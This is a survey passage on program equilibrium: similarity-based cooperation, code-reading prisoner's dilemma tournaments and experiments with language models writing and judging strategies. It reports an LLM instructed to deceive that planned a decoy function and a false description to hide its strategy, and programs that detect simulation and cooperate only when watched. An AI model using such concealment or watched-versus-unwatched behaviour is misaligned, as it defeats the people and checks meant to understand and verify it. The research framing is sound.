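Programs can cooperate with even less information. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies programs that each receive a single number measuring how different the two programs are. In the main example, each program cooperates if its number is at most a threshold set by its programmer. The number is the gap between the two programs' thresholds plus random noise, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 separately for each program.

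If both authors choose a threshold of 1, the gap is 0, the noise never exceeds 1, and both programs always cooperate. If one author lowers the threshold to 1 - x, for some x up to 1/2, the gap becomes x. The changed program cooperates if x plus the noise is at most 1 - x, which has probability 1 - 2x. The other cooperates if x plus the noise is at most 1, which has probability 1 - x. At the standard payoffs, the author who switched gains 2x from defecting more often and loses 3x because the opponent also defects more often, so the average payoff falls from 2 to 2 - x. Raising the threshold does not help either, because it also makes the programs less alike. Two thresholds of 1 are therefore an equilibrium.

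Any other pair of equal thresholds between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium, as is any pair at or below 0, where both programs always defect. Stretching the noise over a wider range makes no difference, because the programmers can raise their thresholds to match. But the shape of the noise matters. If the noise has no upper limit, full cooperation is impossible in equilibrium. If it follows a bell curve and the opponent's defection lowers a program's payoff by 2 instead of 3, each program cooperates at most half the time.

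Forgery is a more serious threat. Oesterheld and colleagues consider players who can make the difference look like 0 with probability m. A player who always defects then gains 1 for certain, but loses 3 only if the opponent's program receives the true difference. Cooperation therefore survives if 3(1 - m) is at least 1, which means forgery can succeed up to two thirds of the time. If forgery always succeeds, the observed difference carries no information and only the base game's equilibria remain, as with undetectable deviations.

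### Which outcomes similarity can support

A folk theorem holds even when the programs see only a single number measuring how different they are. For any outcome that gives each player at least the punishment payoff, some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium. The proof uses a measure that is 0 for the agreed pair of programs and 1 if either player submits anything else, which in effect moves CliqueBot's comparison out of the program and into the measure. The programs therefore need very little information, but someone has to design the measure for the outcome they want.

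More natural measures support fewer outcomes, which can be an advantage. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a second theorem for symmetric games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts for the two players' moves, as in the prisoner's dilemma at the standard payoffs. It requires three things of the measure:

- it treats the two players alike;
- no program looks more similar to a given program than an exact copy does;
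- a player can make its program look as different as possible while playing any strategy it likes.

Any equilibrium then gives both players the same payoff, unless another equilibrium is better for one player and at least as good for the other. This rules out the lopsided agreements that exact code allows, such as the split of 2.6 and 0.2, so the players have no reason to quarrel over whom the agreement should favour. The theorem can fail in other games. For instance, if two cooperators also have to play a form of Chicken, similarity can get them to cooperate without settling who swerves.

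### Learning to cooperate with similar programs

Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks can learn such behaviour. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, a move is a mathematical function with ten inputs and three outputs. A move is more cooperative the closer it is to one target function, and more of a defection the closer it is to another. If both players fully cooperate, each gets -1, and if both fully defect, each gets -5. The two networks took turns improving against each other, and each received a noisy measure of how different the two networks were.

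All 26 runs that started from random networks ended close to mutual defection, with an average payoff of about -5.3. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network separately to do well against both an exact copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. This taught the networks to cooperate when the difference was small and to defect when it was large. When the networks then trained against each other, 26 of the 28 pairs settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about -2.8, a little more than halfway from full defection to full cooperation, and the two players' payoffs were usually nearly equal.

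Much of the networks' cooperation came from the preparation. They cooperated almost fully at the end of it, then lost part of that cooperation as they trained against each other. It is difficult to learn from scratch to cooperate with similar programs, because doing so helps only if the opponent already does the same, and a random network almost never does. This difficulty did not arise in the experiments of Duclaux and colleagues, because their populations included DupocBot from the start.

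## Testing the programs: tournaments and experiments with language models

The theorems about program equilibrium don't show how well the programs would do against a variety of unfamiliar programs. A tournament can measure that, but its ranking holds only for the programs that people happened to enter.

Tit-for-tat owes much of its fame to two tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the 1980s. When researchers later entered every strategy in a library of more than 250, the best program from Axelrod's second tournament came only 16th, according to *A new preprint* (2025). A program's ranking can depend on which other programs enter, so Duclaux and colleagues repeated their population experiments with other sets of programs.

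A tournament can expose a faulty implementation. If the theorems show that a program cannot be reliably beaten, an entry that does so must be exploiting a bug or an assumption that does not hold in the tournament. But the proof is no stronger if 20 entries all fail to beat the program.

### The 2013 tournament

In 2013, Alex Mennen organised a one-round prisoner's dilemma for readers of the online forum LessWrong. Each entrant sent in one function written in Scheme, a dialect of the programming language Lisp. Every program played every other program once and had ten seconds to answer. Each program received only its opponent's code, so it needed a quine to refer to its own. The entrant with the highest total score won half a bitcoin, then worth about $50.

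If a program crashed, ran out of time or returned something other than C or D, Mennen gave it the payoff for cooperating and gave its opponent the payoff for facing a defector.

| | Cooperate | Defect | No valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **No valid answer** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

A player therefore always earns one point less by failing to answer than by defecting, and it never earns more when its opponent fails to answer than when its opponent defects.

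The top three of the 21 entries scored 39, 38 and 36 points. All three ignored the opponent's code and moved at random, with the winner defecting 80% of the time and the other two half the time. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, takes this as a sign that analysing the opponent's code had failed badly.

The official ranking is weak evidence for that because it came from a single run and depended heavily on luck. Three entries all cooperated every time but scored 24, 26 and 28. A participant later replayed the tournament 100 times, and two other programs came out on top on average.

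| Program | Official score | Average over 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with constant cooperators; otherwise waits nine seconds and defects | 33 | 37.1 |
| Copies its simulated opponent if the opponent passes a test | 34 | 36.2 |
| Defects 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| Tosses a fair coin (third place) | 36 | 32.5 |
| Tosses a fair coin (second place) | 38 | 32.0 |
| Always cooperates (three entries) | 24 to 28 | 26.1 |

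The two programs with the highest averages responded to their opponents' code, but this added little to their scores. The copying program defected in every official match, so a program that always defects would probably have done about as well. Its author had expected many more programs that copy their opponents, and so more mutual cooperation.

Random opponents also make copying a poor strategy. Against an opponent that chooses its move by a fair coin toss, defecting earns 2 points on average and cooperating earns 1. A program that simulates this opponent and copies the simulated move earns 1.5, because the simulated toss is independent of the one in the match.

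### A tournament with simulation built in

In a successor tournament in 2014, programs could not see their opponents' source code, but each had a tool for running its opponent. A program could choose each situation to simulate, such as a later round or the opponent's match against a third program. Entrants wrote in Haskell, whose type system let the organiser restrict what their programs could do.

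Each match lasted exactly 100 rounds. In each round, a program scored 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 if both cooperated, 1 if both defected and 0 for cooperating with a defector. After all 11 programs had played each other, the lower-scoring half dropped out and the rest played again, until one program was left or the remaining programs tied. The organiser ran the whole tournament 1,000 times.

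CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot shared first place in 968 of the 1,000 runs, and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot tied with them in 963 of those. TatForTit won the other 32 runs by defecting near the end of its last match.

The three leading programs worked in much the same way. They planned by running the opponent's code instead of reading it. Each simulated later rounds to see whether the opponent would punish a defection, cooperated if it would, and generally defected if it would not. The leaders cooperated with each other because each would have punished a defection. DavidMonRoBot's author thought plain tit-for-tat would have done about as well, because his program could exploit few opponents in the field.

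### Programs of 240 characters

Isaac King later ran a contest in JavaScript on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on the answers to questions. The rules and results are in Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*. Programs could be at most 240 characters long. Each received its own code, its opponent's code, the history of the match and a function for running other programs. A match lasted between 1 and 100 games, each worth 3, 2, 1 or 0 points to a program, and a program's score for the match was its average per game. Each person could enter three programs but had to publish at least two.

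King received 62 entries, of which 42 ran without breaking the rules. Each of these played all 42, including itself, so each would have scored 84 points if all had cooperated.

| Place | Program | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simulates the opponent's reaction to defection | 85.5 |
| 2 | Stored replies to known opponents | 80.0 |
| 3 | Apparently also stored replies | 76.7 |
| 10 | Tit-for-tat | 66.2 |
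| 26 | Always defects | 57.0 |
| 42 | Always cooperates | 42.3 |

The winning program checks whether its opponent would cooperate now, would defect after one defection, and would defect again after a second. If all three are true, the program plays tit-for-tat. Otherwise, it defects. It simulates the opponent against tit-for-tat instead of against itself to avoid an endless regress when the opponent also simulates.

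The programs with stored replies did well because most of the field was public before the deadline, which let their programmers read the other entries themselves and store the best reply to each. To test whether programs can read code, an organiser has to keep the opponents secret until every entry is in.

### What goes wrong, and how to prevent it

**Keywords.** The last-placed program in 2013 searched its opponent's code for keywords. It cooperated if the code contained "quine", or if it contained neither "eval" nor "thread". The simplest possible defector contains none of these words, so the program cooperated with it. An organiser can detect such shortcuts by changing every name in the opponent's code that doesn't affect its behaviour and replaying the match.

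One program in the 2013 tournament waited nine seconds as a trap. An opponent that ran it twice used up its own ten seconds and got 0 points instead of 1. Entrants could protect themselves by putting a timer on each simulation, and the 2014 tournament supplied one. But before the deadline, a participant found that nested timers gave wrong results. With nested timers, a test program meant only to do the opposite of its opponent beat one of the sample programs 500–0 every time.

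**Isolation.** Before the tournament, King disqualified seven JavaScript entries for changing variables that other parts of the tournament could use. He restarted the tournament after each later disqualification, most of which were for syntax errors. For a second contest on Manifold, he planned to run each program in a separate process with the internet switched off. This made the tournament at least a hundred times slower, according to the previous winner, who found that simulations of even simple programs often timed out after 200 milliseconds.

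King's new rules also gave 3 points, the highest payoff in the game, to a program whose opponent failed to answer. Under Mennen's rule, a defector whose opponent ran out of time got 1 point, so there was much more reason under King's to set traps like the nine-second wait.

**Detecting a simulation.** In King's first contest, the function for simulating programs differed slightly from the code that ran the real matches, so a program could tell whether it was being simulated. One entrant wrote a program that shut down the tournament whenever another program simulated it, which disqualified the program running the simulation. The winner avoided detection by including its own copy of the code for real matches.

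This flaw also undermines the theorems about simulation. The equilibrium proof for grounded FairBot assumes that the opponent behaves the same way in a simulation as in the match. A program that cooperates in simulations and defects in matches would score 3 points against grounded FairBot every time.

Some of the JavaScript programs cooperated only with one or a few favoured programs. Against such a helper, a favoured program could defect and get 3 points, while most other programs got about 1. The winner had four helpers, though its author had arranged none of them. Three came from one entrant, who reasoned that the best way to profit was to pick a strong program, improve its chances and bet on it.

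The runner-up had two helpers and the third-placed program had none. If each helper was worth about 2 points, the winner's extra helpers explain at most 4 points of its 5.4-point lead over second place and 8 points of its 8.7-point lead over third. The winner's author likewise found that the top five would have finished in the same order without the helpers.

Mennen allowed one entry per person and banned copying code from other entrants. These rules prevent alliances, but they also prevent the equilibria in Tennenholtz's folk theorem, where all the players submit the same text, so a tournament that bans copying cannot test that theorem. King's second set of rules let a player's own programs cooperate with each other but asked players not to make secret agreements, a request he could not enforce.

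In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Oesterheld discusses two drawbacks of rewarding the top places in a tournament. Entrants may prefer a risky program with a small chance of first place to one with a higher average score, and they gain by hurting rivals even when this earns them no points. He guesses that spite matters little in simple prisoner's dilemmas, because a program has few ways to hurt its opponent without losing many points itself.

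The tournaments contain at least two counterexamples. The programmer who wrote the nine-second wait expected to get 1 point from such opponents either way and wanted to lower their scores. In 2014, TatForTit defected on CheeseBot in the third-to-last round, and as a result TatForTit lost 2 points and CheeseBot lost 5. CheeseBot's author noted that this would be foolish in an ordinary repeated game but was a good trade in the tournament.

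Oesterheld solves this by splitting the entrants into two groups. Each program plays only the other group's programs, and the organiser ranks it only against its own group. Nobody then gains by hurting an opponent. The drawback is a smaller sample, since with 40 entrants each program would face 20 opponents instead of 39.

### Language models as readers and authors

People had to write all these programs by hand, and many had little time or knew the programming language poorly. Language models make entries easier to produce and can read an opponent's code directly. Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner tested both abilities in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*.

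Their reading test used 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Given the code of one program, a model had to predict whether that program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The researchers removed comments and class names in one version of the test and replaced nearly all names with meaningless strings in another. They tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025, and the table shows the share of correct answers for five of them.

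| Model | Original code | No class names | Scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning in steps | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning in steps | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning in steps | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, immediate answer | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The strongest models lost at most a few points when the names were meaningless, so they did not depend on keywords the way the program that finished last in 2013 did. They did worse on the 85 programs that use random numbers, but even a perfect reader could not always be right about these, because some can cooperate for ten rounds in one run and defect in the next. The test also covers only the easier part of the problem, because the opponent always cooperates and never reads any code. The models therefore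 did not have to predict a program that was predicting them.

### Ten rounds of rewriting

In the writing test, two copies of the language model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play against each other. After each match, both could read the opponent's latest program and write a new one. They played ten matches, and the researchers repeated this process ten times for each pairing. The opponents kept changing, unlike the fixed targets in RevengeBench.

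The models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid and collect coins. Any coin earns 1 point, but collecting a coin of the opponent's colour also takes 2 points from the opponent. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave each copy one of three instructions: maximise the score; maximise it cooperatively and without deception; or maximise it and mislead the opponent where useful.

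Another language model, GPT-4o, classified the resulting strategies. Only 9.9% of the programs written after the first match showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. The cooperative authors mostly wrote defences against exploitation, while the deceptive ones most often tried to exploit a weakness and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency. The deceptive authors did not score much more than their opponents.

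The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first match and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma they also became simpler and ended up close to tit-for-tat. The language models still read the code between matches, so the programs had less need to inspect it. The experiment is therefore a limited test of program equilibrium, which depends on programs that respond to code their authors have never seen.

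One example from a deceptive author shows an intention to deceive more clearly than an ability to do so. The author planned a Coin Game program that would predict its opponent's next step and choose the best reply. The author also planned to hide this behind a decoy function and describe the program as a slightly improved simple rule. The finished code contains neither the decoy nor the description, and the look-ahead loop is easy to see. The code also appears to mix up the two coins when it predicts where the opponent will go.

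Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated how a population of the three types of author would evolve if the more successful types spread. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over from every starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of only cooperative authors and of only deceptive authors were both stable. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call the results approximate program equilibria, but they compared only three instructions given to one model. The definition requires checking whether some other program would do better, which they didn't do.

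In a final experiment, DeepSeek-V3 was asked to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, as a less brittle version of CliqueBot. In ten 20-round matches, pairs of independently written programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again 305 times out of 306.

These figures are weak evidence of whether the programs recognised each other. The instructions recommended starting with cooperation and falling back on tit-for-tat when the code was unclear, and two programs that do only this would always cooperate. The instructions also suggested counting words such as "DEFECT" in the opponent's code, the keyword search that failed in 2013. A match against a disguised defector would have been a better test.

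### Strategies written in prose

Glass argues that if a program has to ask a language model what its opponent's code does, the players may as well submit descriptions of their strategies instead of code. In his Open-Strategy Dictator Game, each strategy is a short text. One player, the dictator, receives 60 units and either shares them equally or takes them all. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 reads both texts and decides what the dictator's strategy requires.

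Glass assumes that each further unit is worth less than the one before, and sets the value of v units at ln(1 + v). Sharing then lowers the dictator's value by ln 61 - ln 31 = 0.68 and raises the recipient's by ln 31 = 3.43, about five times as much. Each pair plays two rounds, swapping roles after the first. Over the two rounds, both players get 6.87 if both share and 4.11 if both take. If only one takes, that player gets 7.55 and the other gets 3.43, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

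Players gain from cooperation only because of the assumption about value. If they cared only about the number of units, two sharers would each end up with 60, and so would two takers.

Glass tested nine strategies, each of which also played itself.

| Strategy | When it shares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | The recipient would share with it | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | The recipient cooperates but is not too generous to takers | 59.01 |
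| Chivalry | The recipient would share with someone who always shares | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | The recipient returns cooperation | 56.30 |
| Anti-exploiter | The recipient seems kind or cooperative | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | Copies of the recipient would share with each other | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | The recipient's choice depends on whom it faces | 52.86 |
| Generous | Always | 48.08 |
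| Selfish | Never | 40.43 |

Conditional strategies took the top seven places. Mirror led by only 0.05, and a single different decision by the judge changes a score by 0.68 or 3.43, so the order at the very top means little.

The coalition and Chivalry share with Mirror and take from Selfish, but they take from each other. The coalition punishes Generous for sharing with takers, and Chivalry punishes anyone who would take from Generous. In a model where successful strategies spread, this conflict leads to two stable populations. From 2,000 random starting mixtures, about 80% ended with equal proportions of Mirror, the coalition and the conditional cooperator. The rest ended mainly with Mirror, Chivalry, Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Generous. Nearly all programs share in both populations, but Generous survives only in the second.

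Legibility replaces proof in this game. A strategy is legible if the judge reads it the way it actually behaves. Unlike CliqueBot, a judge can recognise the same rule in different words, but it can also misread a strategy. A player mistaken for a taker loses 3.43, so authors have a strong reason to write clearly. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, matched the original judge on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, respectively. The disagreements were over borderline cases, such as whether the coalition should count Anti-exploiter as too generous.

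The judge also settles questions that the texts leave open. When Mirror meets its own copy, each shares only if the other would, so it is consistent for both to share or for both to take. Löb's theorem settles the similar case of two FairBots, but here the judge simply chose sharing. Claude gave its reasons in a related match, where it had to work out how copies of Mirror would treat each other. It compared them to tit-for-tat players and concluded that they would cooperate. Glass defends this as what Mirror's author probably intended, but a judge with a different view of reciprocity could choose taking without breaking any rule.

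The nine texts total only about 500 words, and none of them is written to mislead the judge. Glass accepts that players might misrepresent their strategies outside the game. In the game, the judge carries out exactly the text the other player has read, so a player cannot promise one thing and do another. A harder test would be to invite strangers to write the texts and offer a prize for the best score, as Mennen did with programs.
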